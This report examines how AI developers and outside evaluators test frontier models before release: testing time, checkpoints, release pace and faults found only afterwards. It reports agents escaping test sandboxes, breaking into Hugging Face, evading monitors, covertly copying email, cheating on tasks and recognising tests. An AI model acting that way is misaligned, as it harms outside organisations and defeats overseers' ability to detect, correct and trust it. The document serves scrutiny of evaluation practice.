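Weapons testers work from a specification, such as how far a missile is supposed to fly, but nobody specifies in advance how well a language model will answer questions about viruses. The uneven strengths of Anthropic's checkpoints show that developers discover many of a model's abilities rather than design them. Evaluators therefore look for abilities that nobody asked for, and they have no list of requirements for judging when they have finished.

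A hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and is used over the internet, is much cheaper to correct than the F-35. Every early F-35 added to the retrofit bill, but a developer can correct or withdraw a hosted model for all its customers at once. A late test result can therefore still change what the developer does.

But a hosted model can reach all its users at once, whereas an air force receives a few aircraft a month. Suppose a model answers 100 million requests a day and causes harm once in every million. Withdrawing it after three days would prevent further harm, but it would already have caused harm 300 times. To rule out that failure rate, testers would have needed about 3 million runs without a failure.

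A developer that releases a model's weights cannot later withdraw the model, because it cannot delete other people's copies. Some open-weight models are not far behind the leaders. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7. Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier, scored 153.4. The margins of error overlap, so the seven-month lag is approximate. A serious fault in GLM-5.2 would be far harder to correct than the same fault in Gemini.

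### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks.

Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and notes that some leads would last moderately longer under a stricter rule. The differences can be small, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6 and it scored 155.9 against 155.6. Four weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9.

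When a developer has only a short lead, delaying a release uses up much of it. If a company expects a rival to overtake its model in seven weeks, four more weeks of testing would take up more than half of its lead. The public loses much less from the delay because a model of nearly the same ability is already available, so a company that considers only its own losses will stop testing too early.

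Frequent releases also leave less time for each evaluation. According to Epoch's release dates, Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 came 70 days later, and Opus 4.8 came 42 days after that. If a full evaluation took one team eight weeks, the team would have two weeks to improve its tests when models were ten weeks apart, but at six weeks apart it would have to start on the next model before finishing the last or skip part of the evaluation.

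Tests also become less useful as models improve. Opus 4.6 solved almost all the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic said that it could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress and that staff had noticed abilities the benchmarks did not capture. Harder tests take time to build, and the faster new models arrive, the sooner existing tests become obsolete.

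Frequent releases have an advantage if each model differs only a little from the one before, because evaluators can concentrate on the changes and users do not suddenly face a much stronger system. Anthropic used this advantage when it compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview. The advantage disappears when a small update changes behaviour greatly or unexpectedly, and it is hard to know whether that has happened without running the tests.

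### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a series of safety tests at OpenAI exposed outsiders to danger, which such tests are supposed to find before it reaches them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations of several models working as agents, meaning they took actions with software tools instead of only answering questions. The models were supposed to stay in sandboxes, isolated computers from which they could not affect the outside world.

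The agents got out, communicated through channels that OpenAI had not approved, and broke into parts of its research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. Many were looking for answers to the evaluation. OpenAI's account gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet against the rules | An OpenAI team saw signs of both |
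| 4–5 July | Caused an outage in a shared system | Security staff responded, but their leaders did not know about the message board |
| 8 July | Regained internet access after repairs | OpenAI had restarted the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI had not noticed |
| 16 July | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs |
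| 20–21 July | | OpenAI made the connection, told Hugging Face and went public |

OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in partly by accident, about nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

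When the security team restarted the evaluations in July, it did not know that colleagues had seen the agents' messages in late May, about six weeks earlier. A similar failure to pass on a known result contributed to the Challenger launch. The team might still have restarted the tests if it had known, because OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the messages meant. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of what its staff knew in May is therefore OpenAI's own.

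The damage to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions over five days. The company said the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the evaluation or a similar one. But they had also obtained credentials for its internal systems, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had chosen how far the agents would go.

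### Why a review before release would have come too late

The model most responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule requiring evaluations only before public release would not have covered it. METR now recommends examining internal development directly. It proposes that developers share evidence on past incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research.

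Internal tests are hard to make safe because evaluators often have to remove the safeguards. They learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses every hacking task, so OpenAI ran the July evaluations with weaker protections than its public products have. OpenAI wanted the results to decide what safeguards a release would need, but without those results it could easily underestimate the protection needed during the test itself.

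In August, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the breach until the company could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A pause would protect outsiders, but if the tests never resumed, whoever decided on the next release would know less about what the model could do.

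### Anthropic's breaches and the later disclosures

Anthropic identified three incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion article by a manager at a security company. Among the incidents at the two companies, the article distinguishes models that broke out of isolation from models that had a route to the internet because of a configuration error. In cases of the second kind, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, so an attack on a real company is weaker evidence that the model would knowingly harm anyone, though the company suffers the same intrusion. The configuration error also means that the evaluators did not know the conditions of their own test.

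Outside evaluators saw related behaviour. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. One agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

OpenAI's later reviews found more cases. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

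California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to the complaint. The figure of more than 80 counts losses of control rather than successful attacks, and a failure rate can't be calculated from it without the number of test runs. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had found.

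The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. It alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, far sooner than in July, but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed a case from a few weeks earlier in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran the scripts or sent an email, and that OpenAI was unsure why it had written them.

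## How long do AI evaluators get, and which version do they test?

OpenAI's own staff ran the July evaluations. Developers also let outsiders test many of their models before release, partly because outsiders have less reason to want a good result. How much a decision-maker can learn from these outside tests depends on how long the testers had the model and whether it was the version customers would receive.

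### Access by model

For many models, nobody has published how long outside evaluators had access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the statements that exist. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen checked parts of it, so the figures should be read with some caution.

The table below uses that list except where a more direct account exists. The more direct accounts are US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, OpenAI's system card for o3, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for GPT-4 comes from a press report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, and US AISI was its American counterpart, now called CAISI. Apollo Research tests models for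 deception, and SecureBio tests them for biological risks. The dates are release dates, except the last two, which are the dates of METR's reports.

| Model and date | Evaluator | Length of access | Version tested | Information supplied or limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Not specified | About 6 months of testing in all | Not stated | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers | Up to about 10 weeks before release | Several checkpoints | Testing continued until late June |
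| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not stated | METR could not cap the model's abilities |
| o1, December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" | A version with faults in using tools | No claims about other versions |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | Not stated | |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Some of OpenAI's own results |
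| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Early checkpoint | Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | More than one checkpoint | Assurances that METR did not verify |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Not stated | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Early checkpoint | UK AISI later confirmed its findings for the final model |
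| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not stated | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire |
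| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | METR lists it as a partnership with Anthropic |

GPT-4's six months are hard to compare with the week or two listed for later models, because the six months cover all of the testing, while most later rows cover one outside group's. Testing time also did not decline steadily after 2024. METR had 6 days with o1-preview, 15 with o3 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

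Testing windows are still short by current standards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Every 2025 and 2026 window of known length in the table is shorter. Some testers had longer. Microsoft's spent several weeks on GPT-5, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

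### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's answer

In April 2025, shortly before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported that testers had "just days" to evaluate OpenAI's newest models and that the work had become less thorough, citing eight people familiar with the testing. According to The Decoder's summary, the sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

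One complaint concerned fine-tuning, which means further training a copy of a model on a chosen subject. Evaluators can use it to estimate how much help a determined person could get from a model on, say, biological weapons. OpenAI had promised such tests, but the newspaper reported that the company had run them only on older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

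OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that the company followed best practice and documented its methods.

The system card published with o3 partly supports OpenAI, since METR had 15 days, which is more than "just days". But METR was one of several groups, and the newspaper's sources may have been describing others. The point about automation is reasonable for tests that send thousands of prompts and score the replies, but less convincing for the slower work of finding out why a model failed.

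### What more days would buy

Suppose an AI agent fails a programming task because it typed a command in the wrong format. The evaluators must read the record of the run, adjust the agent's tools and run the task again, and the new run may expose another problem. If each round takes three days, they can finish two rounds in six days and five in 15 days, however many computers they have.

METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the abilities of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in the time it had. A little work on the agent's tools had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A score that is still rising when access ends gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, but deciding whether the model is dangerous requires an upper limit.

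US AISI and UK AISI had similar trouble with the full o1, which made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. They changed the prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors. After these changes, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned that a version better adapted to tools might do better.

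Evaluators also can't simply borrow the developer's tools. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on command-line tasks, and it scored 57.5% with a general set of tools and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. But when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own tasks, OpenAI's tools seemed to do worse than METR's. This finding was preliminary because METR did not produce a like-for-like comparison in the two weeks.

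Some abilities also show up only after many attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 79% in 30.

Evaluators can find important problems even with short access. In one week with Opus 4.6, CAISI found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. METR found that o3 tampered with the scoring of one task in 5 of 24 runs. But showing that a model can't do something takes far longer than showing that it can, because a few failed attempts don't rule it out, just as a few clean runs don't rule out a high failure rate.

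### When a test of an earlier checkpoint is good evidence

Between the test and the release, a developer may train the model further, add filters, rewrite the instructions that accompany each conversation, or change the default settings. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the final model was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

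The same model weights can behave differently under different settings. Opus 4.6 lets customers choose how much effort it spends on an answer. It scored 55.1% on the command-line tasks at low effort and 65.4% at maximum effort. Anthropic also found that choosing low effort, or turning off extended reasoning, made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. An evaluator who tested refusals only at maximum effort would miss this behavior, even when testing the same weights that customers use.

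A result for an early checkpoint is most useful when it is far below the level that would be dangerous. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. A later checkpoint would have needed a horizon about seven times as long to reach 20 hours, so a modest improvement before release would not have changed METR's conclusion, though it could change the conclusion for a model already close to the dangerous level.

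Evaluators can also repeat part of the test on the final version. UK AISI examined an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 for attempts to sabotage safety research, and later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the released model. A partial repeat is better at detecting changes in common behaviour than in rare behaviour. Suppose a checkpoint gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and later training raises that to 3%. A repeat test of 100 prompts would still have a 19% chance of producing at most one harmful answer, which would look like no change.

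Early results are least reliable for refusals and filters, because developers often work on these last. Published results can also hide changes between versions by combining their scores. For o3's image tests, OpenAI gave testers several near-final checkpoints over time and combined the results, so readers cannot tell whether the later checkpoints were safer.

### What evaluators have to take on trust

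Evaluators learn more from a short test if the developer shares what it already knows. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside groups early checkpoints, some of the company's own results and models with fewer safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

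Evaluators cannot check everything they receive. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published these assumptions and said it had not verified them. If OpenAI had withheld such a technique, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon would have been too low, and METR might not have noticed.

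OpenAI's contracts also require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing results from an unreleased model. METR says that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the report as formal oversight. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the result, but METR accepts no payment for its evaluations.

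Evaluators can also review the developer's evidence instead of running every test themselves. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights, it fine-tuned them to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups could have repeated such large experiments, so OpenAI asked outside groups to critique its methods over several weeks and changed the procedure in response.

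Anthropic has allowed a similar review of its own risk assessments. METR (2026) examined an unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people who rely on it, but the review is dated 12 March, five weeks after the model's release. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a broader report, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Reviewers with this access can find a weak argument faster than they could build new tests, but they still depend on the company's measurements.

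### A model that helped repair its own tests

Developers' own teams run short of time too. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Opus 4.6 to repair the model's own tests "under time pressure" and to analyse the results. The company left out 3 of the 40 Cybench challenges, citing infrastructure and timing.

Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could tamper with the tools meant to measure it. It considered the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it believed models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own, and it had found no evidence of such aims in this model.

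The lack of evidence that Opus 4.6 deliberately interfered with its tests is only partly reassuring, because some of the results came through software the model had helped repair. Anthropic also found that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. But UK AISI found no sabotage in its own tests, and employees had watched the model at work for some time. Deliberate interference therefore seems unlikely, though the evidence would have been stronger if another model or a person had made the repairs.

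Honest mistakes are a more ordinary risk. Suppose 10 of 200 answers are harmful, a rate of 5%. The scoring program crashes on the 20 longest answers, which include 8 of the harmful ones, and someone hurriedly changes the program to skip those 20 answers. The measured rate is then 2 in 180, or about 1%. Anthropic warns that teams on tight timelines may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

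Three months earlier, METR had treated this kind of reliance as a reason for concern. When it estimated that the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was low, it assumed that OpenAI did not use the model for critical safety or evaluation work. OpenAI had assured METR of this, but Anthropic could hardly have given the same assurance about Opus 4.6.

### The right version, and still no reliable number

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, access to the raw chain of thought and a guide to OpenAI's tools. It still could not produce a reliable time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard tools.

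METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
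|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve falls to 50%. A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so its estimate depends on a small number of long ones. When METR excluded the runs in which the model cheated, it had no data for several of these. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

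Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test, which is a real skill but a different one. METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgement is reasonable, but it came largely from evidence other than the test METR had set out to run.

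Another week with the model would have helped only if METR had spent it fixing the loopholes in its tasks and running them again. Writing long tasks that a strong model cannot cheat on is slow work, and evaluators need to do much of it before they get access.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also spoil a test by noticing that it is one. UK AISI compared Opus 4.6 with two earlier Claude models:

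| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being under evaluation | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Judged only by its remarks about testing, Opus 4.6 seemed the least suspicious of the three models, but it was the best at telling tests from real use when the institute asked directly. The comparison of pairs is the more reliable measure because guessing would give 50%, whereas a model could raise its score on single conversations by answering "test" more often.

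A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would. If it behaves better, evaluators can greatly underestimate how often it causes harm. Suppose a model causes harm in 1% of real conversations but never does so when it recognises a test. Evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.5% if it recognises 45.5% of tests, and 0.05% if it recognises 95%.

UK AISI acknowledged that this complicated its results. It had found no sabotage of safety research, but noted that a model might sabotage very rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

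Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, and its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. But the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, and Apollo believed it could learn little more without new experiments that would take significant time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo asked readers not to count its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment, so the preliminary tests should not be treated as a pass in the release decision.

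### METR's case against relying on tests before release

METR had already raised this problem when evaluating o3. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, METR argued that testing a fully trained model allows outsiders to give only limited safety assurances. Stronger assurances might require testing during development, checking for sandbagging and accounting for abilities that evaluators had failed to draw out.

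In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and disclosed misbehaviour, including attempts to make another copy of the model conceal evidence. If a later model shows much less misbehaviour, it may be safer, or training may have taught it to avoid detection, and its test results could look the same either way. Telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, and METR calls this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm".

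METR's confidence in OpenAI's monitoring shows how hard it is to judge such systems from outside. METR's report of 26 June 2026 cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use as a good sign. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice for more than a week. The agents were running in tests rather than in everyday internal use, so the monitoring METR cited may not have covered them.

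## What was learned only after AI models were released?

The attack on Hugging Face happened too late for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol to cover it, and evidence about several other models emerged too late to inform the decision to release them. With more time before release, developers would have had some of this evidence. In other cases, the developer needed a different test, or had the results but had not published them.

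### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users an updated version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, is an unusually frank account of what the company knew at launch:

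| Evidence before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

Some experienced testers disliked how an OpenAI update felt, although its scores were good. OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". OpenAI did not name the people who made the decision.

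A longer trial would probably have made decision-makers more confident in the same mistake. Suppose 60% of users prefer the more flattering answer. A trial with 1,000 users would put that share between about 57% and 63%, and one with 100,000 would put it within a third of a percentage point of 60%. Neither trial would measure whether the flattery was good for users.

The trial was also a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judged the update partly by the same kind of ratings it had used to train it. One of several changes in the update was a new reward signal based on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the problem.

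A test for sycophancy would have been more useful, and researchers at Anthropic had already published one. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the test, which measures how much a model's accuracy falls when users suggest wrong answers. For example, a user asks for an element in sodium bicarbonate and says he thinks it is nitrogen. OpenAI could have run this test on GPT-4o, but a model that corrects a chemistry mistake can still applaud a reckless decision. The testers' unease was a good reason to spend a few more days writing a test for that kind of approval. Some of OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but the company had not yet made their work part of its release process.

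OpenAI discovered the fault by monitoring early use and reading feedback over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode lasted about five days, far less time than any aircraft retrofit. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 300 million of them used the update and one in 100,000 received a seriously harmful answer, that would be 3,000 people. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT offered lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Other users who made the same request might not have been pretending.

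### Unfinished tests and unpublished results

A developer that publishes no safety report on release day may not have finished its tests, or it may be withholding the results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, raised both possibilities about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). If the tests were unfinished, Google's own managers lacked information they could have gained by waiting. Otherwise, only outsiders lacked the results, and Google could have published them without delaying the model.

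The companies had promised to publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others undertook to disclose what their models could do and to be open about their risk assessments. Several reports in 2025 nevertheless came late or not at all:

| System | Release | First safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | OpenAI said it had tested the system rigorously |
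| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, 22 days later | Google called the release "experimental" and said it had already run safety tests |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August, 42 days later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

OpenAI's reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1 was that its reasoning models scored higher on many benchmarks. Their higher scores give some reassurance about GPT-4.1's dangerous abilities, but a weaker model can still refuse harmful requests less reliably or behave worse. OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so the earlier report on GPT-4o could not establish whether GPT-4.1 was safe.

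### Had Google finished testing Gemini?

On 2 April, a Google spokesperson said the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and promised that a report was coming, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google published the report two weeks later as the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It listed tests for dangerous abilities among the evaluations held "prior to release" but contained no results from them.

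Google published those results on 28 April, 34 days after release. In the 9 May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it explained that tests of an older model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google would have had less need to rely on those tests if it had complete results for Gemini 2.5. It had also dropped the words "prior to release" from its description of the evaluations. Google gave no dates for the tests. These clues don't prove that it completed some of the dangerous-ability tests after 25 March, but they make it plausible.

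To allow for development between rounds of tests, Google sets an alert threshold for each danger well below the level at which a model could cause severe harm without added protection. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the dangerous level. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set of hacking tests. It reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the dangerous level, so the margin was wide enough in this case.

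Reaching the threshold led Google to plan more frequent tests and to accelerate its safeguards. If Google learned the result only in April, it started that work several weeks later than it could have.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, before at least one outside test had taken place. It told TIME that it shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after that date. A later release would have let the institute's findings influence the release decision.

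Google's head of product for Gemini said that experimental releases were a way to collect feedback from limited use before a full launch. But Google had already made the experimental model available to all of its free users, a group that TIME puts at hundreds of millions, so the label did not limit how many people the model reached.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, name its outside testers, and give the dates of their tests. With those dates, readers could have told whether the tests were unfinished or merely unpublished. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

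### Grok 4 and the version problem

Grok 4 was released on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* page. On 17 July there was still no safety report, but Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous abilities. Nolan (2025) notes in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Hendrycks gave no details of the results. xAI's model card is dated 20 August, though TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to publish a safety report.

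On the text-only part of a practical virology test, the business version of Grok 4 answered 60% of questions correctly and the consumer version 71%, while human experts averaged 22%. xAI responded with filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. It also reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in its main test.

But for the August card, xAI evaluated the versions that customers were using at the time. It did not say when it had added the filters, and it had changed the model's instructions at least once since July, so readers cannot tell how well protected the July version was. If a company keeps changing a product while its report is late, the report may describe a safer product than the one people first received.

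xAI's standard for acceptable results also came late. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions in a test that puts a model under pressure to lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI's limit for releasing a system as less than 50%, and argues that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misbehaviour. By its account, xAI published the framework containing this limit at about the same time as its first model card. The FDA, by contrast, announced its standard for COVID-19 vaccines before the trials produced their results.

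Users and staff found other faults after release. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompts to correct both.

Testers could have found the second fault before release by asking political questions with search switched on. The surname fault was harder to find in advance because the meme came from an earlier version's antisemitic output that same month. The same question a few weeks earlier would have returned different search results. A model that searches the internet can start to behave differently as online content changes, even if its developer changes nothing.

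Microsoft, which also offers Grok 4 to its customers, found weaknesses through its own safety tests rather than through wide use. The tests found the model less aligned than others Microsoft offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content. For later models, xAI did report testing before release. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, states that the company had evaluated safety-relevant behaviour, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, also refers to pre-deployment testing.

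### A sabotage report five days after launch

Claude Opus 4.6 is a borderline case. Anthropic published a long system card when it released the model on 5 February 2026, but did not publish its separate report on sabotage risk until 10 February. In the original system card, Anthropic stated that it had already prepared the sabotage report and would publish it shortly after launch. By its own account, the delay affected only what outsiders knew at release.

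When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was more capable. It wanted to avoid relying on subjective judgements about whether a model had reached the threshold for automating AI research. Its decision on Opus 4.6 had partly relied on such judgements, so the sabotage report for that model covered the part of the decision with the weakest measurements.

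The five-day delay in publishing the report made little difference to customers, who were unlikely to wait to read it before using Opus 4.6. The delay mattered more to outside critics such as METR, whose review came five weeks after release. Even if the report had been published on launch day, METR's criticism would have come about a month too late to inform the release decision. To use that criticism in the decision, Anthropic would have had to show METR the report earlier or postpone the launch. A five-week postponement would have halved the ten weeks between Opus 4.6's release and its replacement by a newer model.

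### Trials of agents already on sale

In late July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran 122 trials with agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already released Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of the trials, it recorded a total of 19 actions that the agents took without permission.

Those 10 runs are 8.2% of the total. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 4% to 15%. Counting runs is better than counting the 19 actions, because an agent that has broken one rule may break another in the same run.

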